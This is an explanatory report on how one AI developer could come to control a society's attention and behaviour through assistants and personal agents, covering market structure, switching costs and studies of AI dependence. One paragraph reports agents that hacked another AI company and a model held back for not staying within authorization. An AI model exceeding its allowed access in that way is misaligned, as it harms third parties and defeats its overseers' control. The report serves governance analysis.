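# How One AI Developer Could Gain Control over a Society's Attention and Behaviour

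## What control of a society's attention and behaviour would mean

In AI governance, a threat model is a step-by-step account of how some harm could come about. In one such account, a company's AI service becomes so useful or absorbing that most people in a society rely on it. Whoever directs the service then gains power over what people there notice, believe and do. The company is an AI developer, which means it trains an AI model and decides how the model behaves for everyone who uses it. People sign up because the service is good, and the developer's power grows as more of them join, without any use of force.

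### Assistants, personal agents and their copies

An assistant is an AI service that answers questions and gives advice in conversation. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. A personal agent is an assistant that also acts for its user, for instance by buying, booking or writing messages. OpenAI introduced personal agents called "dots" in September 2026. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that a dot is always on and does not wait for a prompt. It flags changes in the user's email and calendar, browses websites on its own remote computer, and can pay for purchases, though the user confirms every payment. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that, during OpenAI's testing, a dot found that its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, drew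 up the invoice and sent it once the user approved.

Users of an AI assistant are all talking to the same model, even though each seems to have their own assistant, with a memory of past conversations and perhaps a name they picked. The model is a very large file of numbers, kept in data centres rather than on the user's phone. The app sends each conversation there, and identical copies of the model produce the replies. Training fixes much of how the copies behave, and the developer can add written instructions that every copy receives along with the user's words. ChatGPT's study mode, a setting for students, runs on such instructions, which OpenAI says it wrote with teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy (quoted in Willison, 2025). If OpenAI edits them, the service behaves differently toward every student who turns the mode on.

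Replacing the model goes further, and OpenAI does this routinely. The ChatGPT release notes from OpenAI (2026) announce a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A release takes only one decision even when the rollout is staggered, as it was for dots, which reached the UK and much of Europe about two months after their launch. Agents follow the same pattern. Dots start with built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask, Engadget reports, and users can then add their own.

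A bank that wants its ten thousand advisers to push a bad product has to tell all of them, and some would refuse and one would tell a journalist. An AI developer that wants its model to do the same needs only the few employees who can edit the model's instructions or retrain it. The exception is a model that anyone may download. Willison ran versions of two Chinese models on a laptop, and their developers cannot alter those copies.

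### Influence, dependence and control

Influence is weaker than dependence or control. A company influences people if something it does changes what they notice, believe or do. A person or institution depends on a service when giving it up would leave them much worse off than if they had never adopted it. Control is more than a large amount of influence. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Control of a society's attention and behaviour is this kind of power over what most people notice and do. Whoever has it can decide how the population's attention and behaviour should change and expect that change to happen, and people who object have no practical way to avoid it.

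*OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that, at its developer conference, OpenAI demonstrated a dot that detected from its user's calendar that they were working through dinner, then suggested food delivery options with prices. Suppose it lists three restaurants, with a noodle bar at the top, and the tired user picks the first one. This is influence rather than control, because a flyer through the letterbox could have had the same effect.

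Two years later, the agent holds the user's payment details and a record of their nut allergy. The user has deleted the delivery apps and no longer knows which local restaurants are still open. To do without the agent, they would have to rebuild what a neighbour who never had one still has. A user can become dependent in this way even if the agent is perfectly fair in choosing where to order.

Control would mean that the developer could change how its agent ranks restaurants for everybody and so get a whole city to eat more often at one chain. Users would have no other agent worth switching to, and restaurants would have no other way to reach them. The ranking would affect behaviour by first directing attention, since users would never think of the restaurants left off the list.

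The "could" in that description matters. Political philosophers say that people are under domination when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not anyone uses that power. A developer that never touched the ranking would still have this kind of power over the city's dinners. So the fact that a company has never interfered is only weak evidence that it lacks control, since it may hold the power for years before it has a reason to use it.

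### The five conditions

For one developer to reach that position over a whole society, five things have to be true together.

1. Reach: most people in the society use the service, or deal with institutions that do.
2. Dependence: giving the service up would cost them much more than never having started.
3. Ability to steer: when the service shows or says something different, people choose or believe something different.
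4. Central direction: one firm, or a few people inside it, can decide on such a change and carry it out across the whole service.
5. Lack of exit: users cannot, at a bearable cost, move to a rival, return to older ways of doing things, or get a government to step in.

A developer that lacks reach, users' dependence or the ability to steer them usually has a more familiar kind of power. Without reach, it has only a following, and people outside the service still see the news stories and candidates it leaves out and can tell its users about them. Without dependence, users who get slanted advice can stop using the service, as they would stop reading a bad newspaper. A company that lacks only the ability to steer resembles a water utility. It has real power because it can threaten to turn off the tap, but the threat works only if people hear it, and the water doesn't change their opinion of the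 company.

Control requires central direction, which is easy to overlook because influence that nobody directs can still do harm. A University of Copenhagen study, summarised by Interia Geekweek, collected about 70 million statements from 27 language models on 155 topics concerning 12 countries. Even GPT-5, the model with the most varied answers, gave at least 18.7 percent less diverse information than Google's search engine. If people swap search for chatbots, a narrower range of facts may reach them. But the study found lower diversity in all the models, so it looks like a side effect of how developers build them rather than an effect that someone chose and could aim at an election.

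Lack of exit is a separate condition from dependence, because a person may be unable to do their job without an assistant and still be able to switch to another one in an afternoon. Stead and Hobbs similarly distinguish two ways a society could become technologically dependent. Advanced AI could become essential to the society's functioning, or the alternatives could disappear. If AI becomes essential while several suppliers survive, the industry as a whole gains power. A single developer gains that power only if the other suppliers drop out or become too hard to switch to.

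Two of the conditions are open to challenge. One is reach, which is arguably unnecessary because a few thousand legislators, judges and editors make most of the decisions that count. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which AI-powered lobbying is tailored to each member of the US Congress. This stronger form of lobbying would be dangerous, but it would fall short of controlling a society, because the public would keep its own sources of information and could notice its representatives behaving oddly.

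The objection to requiring lack of exit is harder to answer. Being able to leave doesn't protect people who see no reason to, and if the steering is subtle enough, users will stay even with a good rival one click away. This seems right but incomplete, because a developer who relies on subtlety can push only as far as users, journalists and competitors fail to notice. To keep control after being discovered, the developer would need users to be unable to leave.

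### How this differs from a coup or a rogue AI

A military coup hardly depends on the habits of daily life, and very few people may be enough to carry it out. 80,000 Hours cites the president of Dahomey, whom 60 troops deposed in 1967. The article describes how someone might take over a state with military AI systems that obey an official instead of the law, have been made secretly loyal to a small group, or have been hacked. Gaining control through attention, by contrast, requires most of the population to take part willingly every day. It is also harder to date. Citizens can usually say when a coup took place, but a helpful service may become unavoidable without any clear moment when it happened.

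The other neighbouring worry is an AI system that acts against its own developer, in pursuit of goals that nobody meant it to have. In the scenario this report covers, the danger is that the AI does what the developer tells it. This threat therefore requires reliable obedience, which safety researchers want for other reasons and developers do not fully have. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quotes a safety executive at the company who said that it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization". Over the summer OpenAI's agents had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. A developer whose models exceed their instructions meets the fourth condition less fully than the diagram of identical copies suggests. 80,000 Hours makes a related point, that people who fear an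 AI might turn on them will be less willing to use it to seize power.

The two worries overlap. According to the same article, many scenarios will probably involve some of both, with humans and AI systems each gaining power at everyone else's expense.

### Where the idea comes from

In a 1971 essay on designing organisations for an information-rich world, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. He concluded that a new computer system reduces the demand on people's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An agent that reads forty emails and mentions two does this. According to Engadget's live coverage, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented dots with the claim that they had helped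 him reclaim his attention and use his phone less. Simon was writing about organisations and the filters they might build for themselves. If an outside company builds one filter for everyone, it decides which information reaches its users as well as relieving them of overload.

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) described a commercial motive for influencing behaviour. Zuboff argued that internet companies gather far more data about behaviour than they need to run their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell those predictions to other businesses. Predictions are most reliable when the company helps to bring them about, so firms have a reason to move from forecasting behaviour to nudging it. One of the book's examples is the phone game Pokémon Go, whose makers charged businesses for the players it brought to their premises.

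Assistants now carry advertising too. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* explains that people use ChatGPT to decide what to buy and where to go, and that relevant options are valuable to someone close to a decision if the company labels them clearly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT ads reached $1 billion in annualised revenue less than 200 days after launch. Users can see and discount a labelled advert, unlike Zuboff's hidden nudge, but OpenAI now earns money from being present when they make a choice.

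Zuboff wrote about data and prediction, while *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is about argument. It quotes a forecast by the writer Wei Dai of systems that would take any conclusion and a target audience and return the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. Another commenter asks whether most people already live in a world where taking arguments at face value is a weakness that others exploit. Kokotajlo labels the essay speculation, and expects that persuasion tools would probably improve slowly, that defences would improve too, and that society's collective reasoning would get worse, though not massively.

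80,000 Hours has since described a broader worry, that most people could become less able to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. It calls this epistemic interference and suggests four sources.

- Companies and governments may hide what they are doing with AI.
- Events may move so fast that only those with the best AI systems can follow them.
- AI advisers may lean towards the companies that built them.
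- Those with superior AI may run deliberate campaigns of persuasion.

The biased advisers are most relevant to the threat model, and the article gives two possible causes. The developer might train the bias in on purpose, or nobody there might have thought carefully about how training could bias the advice in the company's favour. In the second case nobody would have intended the bias, so there would be no order or memo for an investigator to find.

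The article acknowledges that these claims have little support. It describes three ways AI could concentrate power: power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference, which it calls the least studied. It judges that epistemic interference alone probably would not lead to extreme concentration, but would stop people from noticing and resisting something else. This is a weaker claim than that a developer could control a society through its assistants, so the five conditions have to justify the stronger one.

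### How many people use such a service now

Altman told the September conference that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's live coverage. In its written statement on advertising, OpenAI gave the figure as more than 1 billion. Most recently, at a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI disclosed that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat, citing Business Insider. The same report puts weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, so the public total has barely moved since September. Before that it had climbed quickly, from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* provides a rough outside check, an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that the app passed 1 billion monthly users in May.

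That is about one person in seven worldwide. The threat model concerns whole societies, however, and the share can be smaller within a single society. CIOL's *ChatGPT passes 900 million weekly users as paid base grows* reports that India was ChatGPT's second-largest market in early 2026, with around 100 million weekly users. That is roughly one Indian in fourteen. A weekly count also treats a person who asked for one recipe the same as a person who works in the service all day, so it measures reach but not dependence.

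No single developer now meets all five conditions. Central direction is the closest to being in place, though models may disobey. The condition on exit is the most clearly unmet, because users can choose among many agents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* describes an increasingly crowded market for personal agents, including products from Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and cites an estimate of 2.8 million downloads for Meta's agent, Muse, in its first two weeks. That is small beside 1.2 billion, and OpenAI's dots are so far available only to paying customers. But the article also reports that personal agents work best when users give them broad access to their data, apps and accounts. Someone who has spent a year giving one agent that access and correcting its mistakes has a reason not to start again with another.

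## How one service could come to reach most people

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports in its opinion *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the worldwide "AI agents" sector in May 2026. The authority uses that term for both assistants such as ChatGPT and software that acts for its user. The figure is a Sensor Tower estimate that the authority took from the French technology site 01net, which reported in its headline that ChatGPT had lost its majority of the market for the first time.

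A developer could reach most people in a country without driving out its rivals, because people can use more than one service. If everyone in a town used two assistants equally, each would have half the market but reach the whole town. ChatGPT had 21.6 million visitors in France in September 2025, according to the audience-measurement firm Médiamétrie, which the authority cites. That is close to a third of the population, and rivals may have gained users since then without reducing ChatGPT's reach. To have most people to itself, a developer would need the market to tip, meaning that its lead would reinforce itself until the other providers no longer mattered.

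### Easy to start, hard to grow

The authority argues that launching an assistant is fairly easy but growing it into a large service is hard. A newcomer can skip the most expensive step, training a model. It can rent one through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another company's model for a fee, or download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run. Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200. Even companies that could afford to train their own often use someone else's. Amazon's shopping assistant has used Anthropic's Claude, and Apple has agreed to run its new version of Siri on Google's Gemini.

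A company that rents its AI model from another company depends on that supplier, which sets the price, decides on updates and often sells a competing assistant. The company can also lose access at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the order some weeks later.

Because companies can rent a model and offer it under their own brand, ten assistants with ten names may run on two or three models. A count of brands therefore exaggerates how many developers shape the answers, and a developer can reach people who have never heard of it. It has less influence over those people than over its own users, because the company in between adds its own instructions and can switch to another developer's model.

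A newcomer can't rent users. One company told France's Autorité de la concurrence that the main obstacle is often access to the places where people would come across an assistant, rather than the ability of the model. The authority's opinion relies heavily on statements like this. According to *AI agents*, an English summary of the opinion, the public consultation drew around 40 contributions, and AI developers and online retailers with money at stake wrote many of the ones it quotes. The authority also reports a fact that counts against its argument, that OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the three leaders without owning a phone operating system, an office suite or a messaging app.

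### The assistant that is already there

Srinivasan (2026), in *Assistant Neutrality in the Age of Generative AI*, points out that a phone's side button or wake word opens a preset assistant before the user has compared any. Google can make Gemini the default on Android phones, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners use. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel. Meta AI answers questions inside WhatsApp, which has about 3 billion users. People who already use these products can start using the built-in assistant without changing their habits.

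The built-in assistant also tends to have better access. To rearrange a meeting, an assistant may need to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply, and an outside company may get only part of the way. Software firms told the French authority that even a rival with a working connection to an office suite does not get the same depth of access as the suite's own assistant. (In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rivals, a decision that Google has appealed, according to Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*.)

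The evidence is mixed on how many users an assistant gains from being a default. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), puts Meta AI's market share below 1 percent in January 2026, despite its place in WhatsApp. ChatGPT has been available inside Siri under a 2024 deal with Apple, and the French opinion cites press reports that OpenAI was disappointed with the number of users this brought. Both cases suggest that people will use an assistant they prefer even when another is more convenient.

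Neither case is conclusive. Chatbot market shares are often based on visits to websites, which would miss most conversations that take place inside WhatsApp. The press reports said the Siri integration disappointed because Apple showed ChatGPT so little to iPhone owners, so a default may have little effect when users barely see it. Gemini grew from 400 million monthly users to more than 900 million in the year to May 2026, but Google both improved the model and placed it in more products during that year, and it isn't possible to tell from the totals which contributed more.

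In the US government's case against Google over search, the judge limited the company's ability to sign exclusive default contracts. Srinivasan notes that this limit covers the Gemini app. However, Google may still favour Gemini in its own products.

### What a large user base is worth

Every conversation gives the developer some evidence of what people ask for and whether the answer satisfied them. The developer can use this evidence to improve the service, which attracts more users, who supply more evidence. The French competition authority thinks established firms also benefit from private data, search engines that can find and rank recent pages, and licences to use news. Meta reportedly pays tens of millions of dollars a year to license News Corp titles such as the *Wall Street Journal*.

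This loop is weaker than the one that built social networks. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, which economists call a direct network effect. The authority sees no such effect among assistants, since ChatGPT doesn't become more useful to someone when a neighbour signs up. But there are indirect effects, because a large audience attracts app makers, shops and advertisers, which make the service more useful or help pay for free access.

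ICLE doubts that even the data advantage matters much. It argues that useful data is becoming more abundant, partly because companies can now generate it artificially, and that the big platforms' existing data has not made their assistants decisively better than those of startups. The French authority finds that the data barrier is lower for professional tools, which can rely on the client's own documents instead, and highest for general-purpose assistants and news. A developer would reach a whole society through these last two kinds of service.

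Serving the answers is also expensive. The opinion cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that one response cost about 4 cents in 2023, while a complex task organised by an agent costs $1.20 on average in 2026. At that price, one such task a day for each of 100 million free users would cost almost $44 billion a year. A firm with large profits from another business can bear such losses for longer than a startup can. It may also own its data centres, whereas newer companies have to buy computing power from competitors. Anthropic, for example, rents capacity in a data centre belonging to SpaceX, which sells the rival assistant Grok.

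High running costs favour size only in some respects. Once an older kind of program was written, supplying it to another million customers cost almost nothing, so the biggest seller had the lowest cost per customer. An assistant's costs rise with each question. The leader's advantage is that it can spread fixed costs, such as training a model or employing lawyers to deal with regulators, over more users, and can wait longer for profits. The French authority describes how a developer could benefit from waiting, by selling cheaply until its customers had built their work around the service and then raising the price. Some business customers have already found that a change to usage-based pricing could double or triple their bills, though rising costs alone may explain this.

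### Memory and the cost of leaving

A switching cost is the time, data, habits or contacts a user loses by moving to a rival service. For someone who only chats with an assistant, the French authority's examples are past conversations and the project folders that hold standing instructions. Someone with a personal agent would also have to set up a new one and correct its mistakes from scratch.

Developers have a commercial reason to encourage this. According to von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, so developers are looking for another way to keep their customers, which agents could provide.

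A small calculation shows how the effect builds up. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a rival agent would be worth *a* euros a year more to a user than the present one, once it had learned as much about them. The user expects to keep it for *T* years, and moving costs *C* euros once. Leaving is worthwhile only if

*a* × *T* > *C*, which is the same as *a* > *C* / *T*.

Let *T* be three years. Connecting accounts and learning the new app takes two hours, and teaching the new agent takes four hours for each year spent with the old one. If the user values an hour at €15, the cost of moving after *m* years is 30 + 60*m* euros, and the rival has to be better by 10 + 20*m* euros a year. The last column of the table shows the results under the gentler assumption that half of what the agent has learned goes out of date each year.

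| Years with the present agent | One-off cost of moving | Yearly advantage a rival needs | The same, if half the memory goes stale each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €30 | €10 | €10 |
| 1 | €90 | €30 | €30 |
| 3 | €210 | €70 | €45 |
| 5 | €330 | €110 | €49 |

On the harsher assumption, a rival that is €100 a year better can win over anyone new to agents but not someone who has used one for five years. The same threshold means that a developer with an equally good rival could raise its prices or worsen its recommendations by the equivalent of €110 a year before the five-year user would gain by leaving.

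Fast progress can make people less willing to switch agents, because waiting for the next one may seem wiser. If the user expects another, better agent within a year, *T* falls to one and the five-year threshold rises from €110 to €330. On the gentler assumption, the five-year threshold rises only from €49 to €146, and further years of use add almost nothing to it, because the user keeps losing old memory while adding new. Which column is closer to the truth depends on whether the agent knows mostly lasting facts, such as a nut allergy, or things that soon go out of date, such as a list of current projects.

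Developers can also make it easier to switch to their own service. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool for importing what another assistant knows about a user. The user pastes a request supplied by Claude into the old assistant, then copies the answer back into Claude. Gemini soon offered something similar in France. If such a tool transferred 80 percent of the memory, the five-year user in the example would need an advantage of only €30 to switch. The French authority is cautious about these tools because the old assistant's developer could instruct the assistant to refuse the request. The tools are also better suited to people who are switching permanently than to people who want to keep two assistants up to date.

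OpenClaw, an open-source agent, avoids most of this lock-in by keeping its memory and preferences on the user's own machine. FitzGerald (2026) explains in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* that a program there manages the connections to email and calendar and passes the relevant details to whichever model the user has chosen. The user can switch from Claude to ChatGPT or an open-weight model with a one-line command. So lock-in is a developer's choice rather than a technical necessity, although FitzGerald adds that the leading companies are not choosing the open design.

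An agent's memory of its users makes it harder for them to switch, which protects each company's existing position, including those of the second and third largest. Memory alone would therefore not let one company dominate the market. To do that, a developer would also have to get far ahead before most people had settled on an agent, or persuade them to let its agent handle so much of their daily lives that no other agent could catch up.

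### One agent for everything

Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) describes their common ambition as becoming a "universal digital intermediary". People would buy groceries and clothes, book holidays, use government services, follow the news and write to friends through a single assistant instead of dozens of apps and websites.

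Colville's essay introduced a November 2026 report by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group whose European office von Thun directs. The argument begins with the products that the largest companies already own. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products, from email to maps, that surround the two companies' assistants. Many of them steer people towards the company's other services. Owners of such products can distribute and connect their agents in ways that nobody else can match. If users then become locked in, the threat of losing them no longer restrains the company. It becomes a gatekeeper that others must go through to reach their customers or audience, and it can charge merchants high commissions or decide which news people receive.

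The first steps in this argument have already happened, but the later ones are forecasts. Even von Thun accepts that the market for agents is still competitive, unlike those for search and social media. The argument also fits Google, Microsoft and Meta better than OpenAI, which has the most widely used assistant but no large range of older products to connect it to.

A universal agent also needs access to other companies' services, and many companies are refusing it. The Journal's opinion column *Could an AI agent work for you* reports that Delta Air Lines has stopped agents from booking flights, that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and that JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Bank of America are blocking outside agents from customer accounts. Meta has signed deals with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. The column compares this to television streaming, where viewers ended up with five subscriptions.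 The owner of an agent that can shop at Walmart but not at Amazon would find it hard to control a society's shopping.

Over time, though, blocking AI agents could help one service reach most people. Bostoen and Krämer, in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI*, distinguish between a phone system's owner shutting out other companies' agents and a powerful agent shutting out other businesses. A company that succeeds at the first may end up able to do the second. And if retailers insist on individual deals with developers, the developers with the most users will get the best ones.

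Agents also need a common technical language to deal with thousands of smaller businesses. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, a business builds one connection that any compatible assistant can use. Google has developed a standard that lets agents communicate with each other, and Google and OpenAI have each launched a protocol for shopping. The French authority found that anyone can adopt these standards and that none has yet become universal. But most companies that responded to its consultation feared that a dominant firm, or a small group, could take control of a standard and impose its own terms on others. According to InfoCom's *Ο BEREC εντοπίζει κινδύνους για το ανοιχτό διαδίκτυο από την AI* (2026), a draft study by Europe's telecoms regulators concludes that MCP could make it easier to change provider, or could strengthen whoever controls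 the interface that the public uses.

A developer may be able to exert control more effectively through its directory of services than through the protocol that connects them to its assistant. Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores* describes how the main developers are building lists of approved services into their assistants. The company that decides which services to present takes over part of the role that app icons used to play. A bakery can adopt the standard protocol for free and still never appear when somebody nearby asks for bread.

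For now, little trade passes through these channels. Assistants send online shops in France less than 5 percent of their visitors. Some companies told the authority that the share could approach 25 percent by 2030, but that figure is a guess by companies that compete in the industry. In a French survey from early 2026, 57 percent said that wanting to keep full control was an obstacle to letting an agent buy things. Regular AI users were less reluctant, so this resistance may fade as more people get used to assistants.

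### How strong the competition is

ICLE argues that regulators are wrongly treating AI as a repeat of search and social media. Its best evidence is the rapid fall in ChatGPT's share of the world's chatbot traffic, from about 86 percent between April 2024 and March 2025 to about 65 percent in January 2026. The 01net headline from June, which put ChatGPT below half, used a different measure but also suggests a decline. In another paper, ICLE observes that startups, not the established giants, took the early lead in generative AI. Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the US search case, called the market "highly competitive". He refused to forbid Google from favouring Gemini in its Chrome browser, reasoning that Google's competitors promote their own AI in the same way.

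These are good reasons to doubt that ChatGPT's early lead would have grown into a monopoly by itself, but they are weaker evidence that nobody can build one. Much of ChatGPT's lost share went to Gemini, whose owner controls Android, Chrome and the leading search engine. Colville worries about this kind of company. ICLE itself acknowledges in *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* that concerns about entrenched platforms remain important.

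Many people also use several competing services, which economists call multi-homing. According to the French authority, individuals and businesses often do this with assistants because basic versions are free and some assistants are better at particular jobs, though its opinion gives no figures. Using several assistants protects people in a way that market shares don't measure, because somebody who asks two assistants the same question can notice when one leaves something out.

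The habit of using more than one chatbot seems unlikely to carry over to personal agents. Asking a second chatbot takes only a minute, but two agents managing the same calendar may accept invitations for the same evening, and each would have information only about the part of a person's life it had handled. The authority warns that users could become locked in if they each came to favour one agent and had no good way to transfer their data.

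Open-weight models also limit the leaders. The authority compared rankings from July 2026 and found that the best open-weight models came close to the leading closed ones and often beat older closed ones. If a dominant developer raised its prices or made its assistant worse, another company could build a replacement on one of these models instead of training its own. But the new service would start with no users and no stored information about the people who switched to it, and it would need a great deal of computing power to serve a whole country.

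### What would tip the market

One service could win most users through a lasting lead in quality. The five-year user in the example ignores a rival that is €100 a year better but would switch to one that was €500 a year better. An agent that could reliably do a person's taxes when no other agent could might be worth that much. So far such leads have been short. The French opinion cites Stanford University's finding that OpenAI was clearly ahead at the start of 2023 and that Google, Anthropic and others then closed most of the gap. A developer would have to stay well ahead until large numbers of people had switched to its service, and those people would have to stay after rivals caught up.

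Exclusive access could have the same effect even if all the models were equally good. If a country's main banks and shops accepted only the same agent, most people would need it even if they preferred another. Today's deals between Meta and a few retailers fall far short of this, and open protocols make it less likely. They let a shop serve every agent through one connection, so a shop that chooses a single partner loses sales. A more realistic route would be a phone operating system that gave full access only to its developer's own agent, but only if people also stopped using a second assistant.

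Competitors could run out of money even if no one outperformed them. Free assistants depend on investors, advertisers or profits from another business. If investors stopped funding them while a task still cost around a dollar, smaller providers would have to charge for everything or close, and their users would probably move to whichever company could still afford to be free. A large firm could also buy a struggling competitor and take over its users and their stored memories, which would spare those users the effort of moving.

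Timing matters a lot. People who have never had a personal agent have no stored memory to lose, so providers can still compete for them on equal terms, apart from the advantage of being the default. That group is very large today, but it shrinks each month. A company that is ahead when most people choose their first agent could keep much of its lead for years, even if a better agent came out soon afterwards.

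## How users come to depend on the service

An agent's stored memory makes it hard for users to switch to a rival. People can also come to depend on AI in ways that would persist if they switched, because the people themselves have changed.

A person depends on a service only if quitting would leave them much worse off than someone who never used it. Someone who loves their dishwasher but gets rid of it isn't dependent in this sense, because they go back to washing plates by hand, like a neighbour who never had one. For quitting to leave a user much worse off, they must have formed a habit or an emotional attachment, or lost a skill, or other people must have changed their behaviour. The best evidence on habit and on pressure from others comes from social media, while researchers have studied attachment and skill in trials with AI models.

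### Habit and weak self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) distinguishes habit formation from self-control problems, which people often conflate when they talk about addiction. A product is habit-forming if using it today makes a person want it more later. A person has a self-control problem if they use a product more than they would have chosen in advance. For example, someone who runs every day as planned has a habit but not a self-control problem.

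A simplified model with both features needs two equations:

*habit tomorrow* = *r* × (*habit today* + *use today*)

*use today* = *a* + *g* + *b* × *habit today*

Here *r* is the share of the habit that survives until the next day, and *b* is how strongly the habit increases use. *a* is the number of minutes a person would choose on reflection, and *g* is the number that temptation adds. With the invented values *r* = 0.5, *b* = 0.4, *a* = 42 and *g* = 18, use settles at 100 minutes a day. Without temptation it would settle at 70. The 18 minutes of temptation add 30 minutes of daily use because they also strengthen the habit.

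The economists measured habit and self-control separately in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe in a 2026 policy brief with the same title. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit, the economists gave people a temporary incentive to use these less. Use stayed lower after the incentive ended, which would not happen if people decided afresh each day. To test self-control, they let people set limits on their own future screen time. Offering these limits cut use substantially, although someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to want them.

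Allcott and colleagues fit their own, fuller model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. They also find that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems, so new users are unlikely to foresee the habit.

The figure doesn't apply to assistants. A social media feed has no end, whereas a question to ChatGPT is finished once the answer arrives, and a personal agent that works in the background may reduce its user's screen time. The habit an assistant creates is more likely to be asking before thinking, which could begin with trivial questions and spread to important ones. Screen time would be a poor measure of this habit, because someone who asks only one question a day could be relying on the assistant to decide whether to leave their husband.

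### Emotional attachment

Few people go looking for an AI friend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Four percent did so daily. Most had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5 percent had used an app designed for companionship. Attachment can therefore start when someone asks for help with a cover letter and ends up talking about losing a job.

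In 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues) reported a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more of all three. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

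*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence from the same 981 people, because it compares the randomly assigned topics. Participants said before and after the month whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. They could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
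|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of daily use changed people's preferences only when they were free to talk about their lives or were instructed to. The researchers adjusted for some differences between the groups at the start. The drop in choosing a human was statistically clear only in the personal group.

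Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people described a recent emotional experience to either an AI or a stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to the stranger. This held even for people who had asked for a human and been given the AI. They rated its emotional support as highly as people who had wanted an AI had expected to. The comparison is limited because a stranger is a poor stand-in for a sister or a best friend. Both the trial and the experiments also recorded only what people said they would do, without checking whom they later turned to.

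An attachment may persist for different reasons than it began. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and in addiction a person can want something more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern by adjusting the numbers inside an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it warmer or colder. They made five versions. The one at the warm end used humour, simulated emotion and talk about itself to build a relationship with the user, and the one at the cold end was formal and distant. Each of the 2,028 adults in the study talked to an assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

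In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People reported more sadness each week about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions, and felt less understood. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did. The researchers classed 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they came to want the AI more but like it less. Another 45 percent came to both want and like it more, which could describe any growing friendship.

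Most of that 23 percent would have shown the pattern with a cold model too. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person developed it for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Warmth's other effects were strongest at moderate levels, and the median model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to the level that produced the most attachment.

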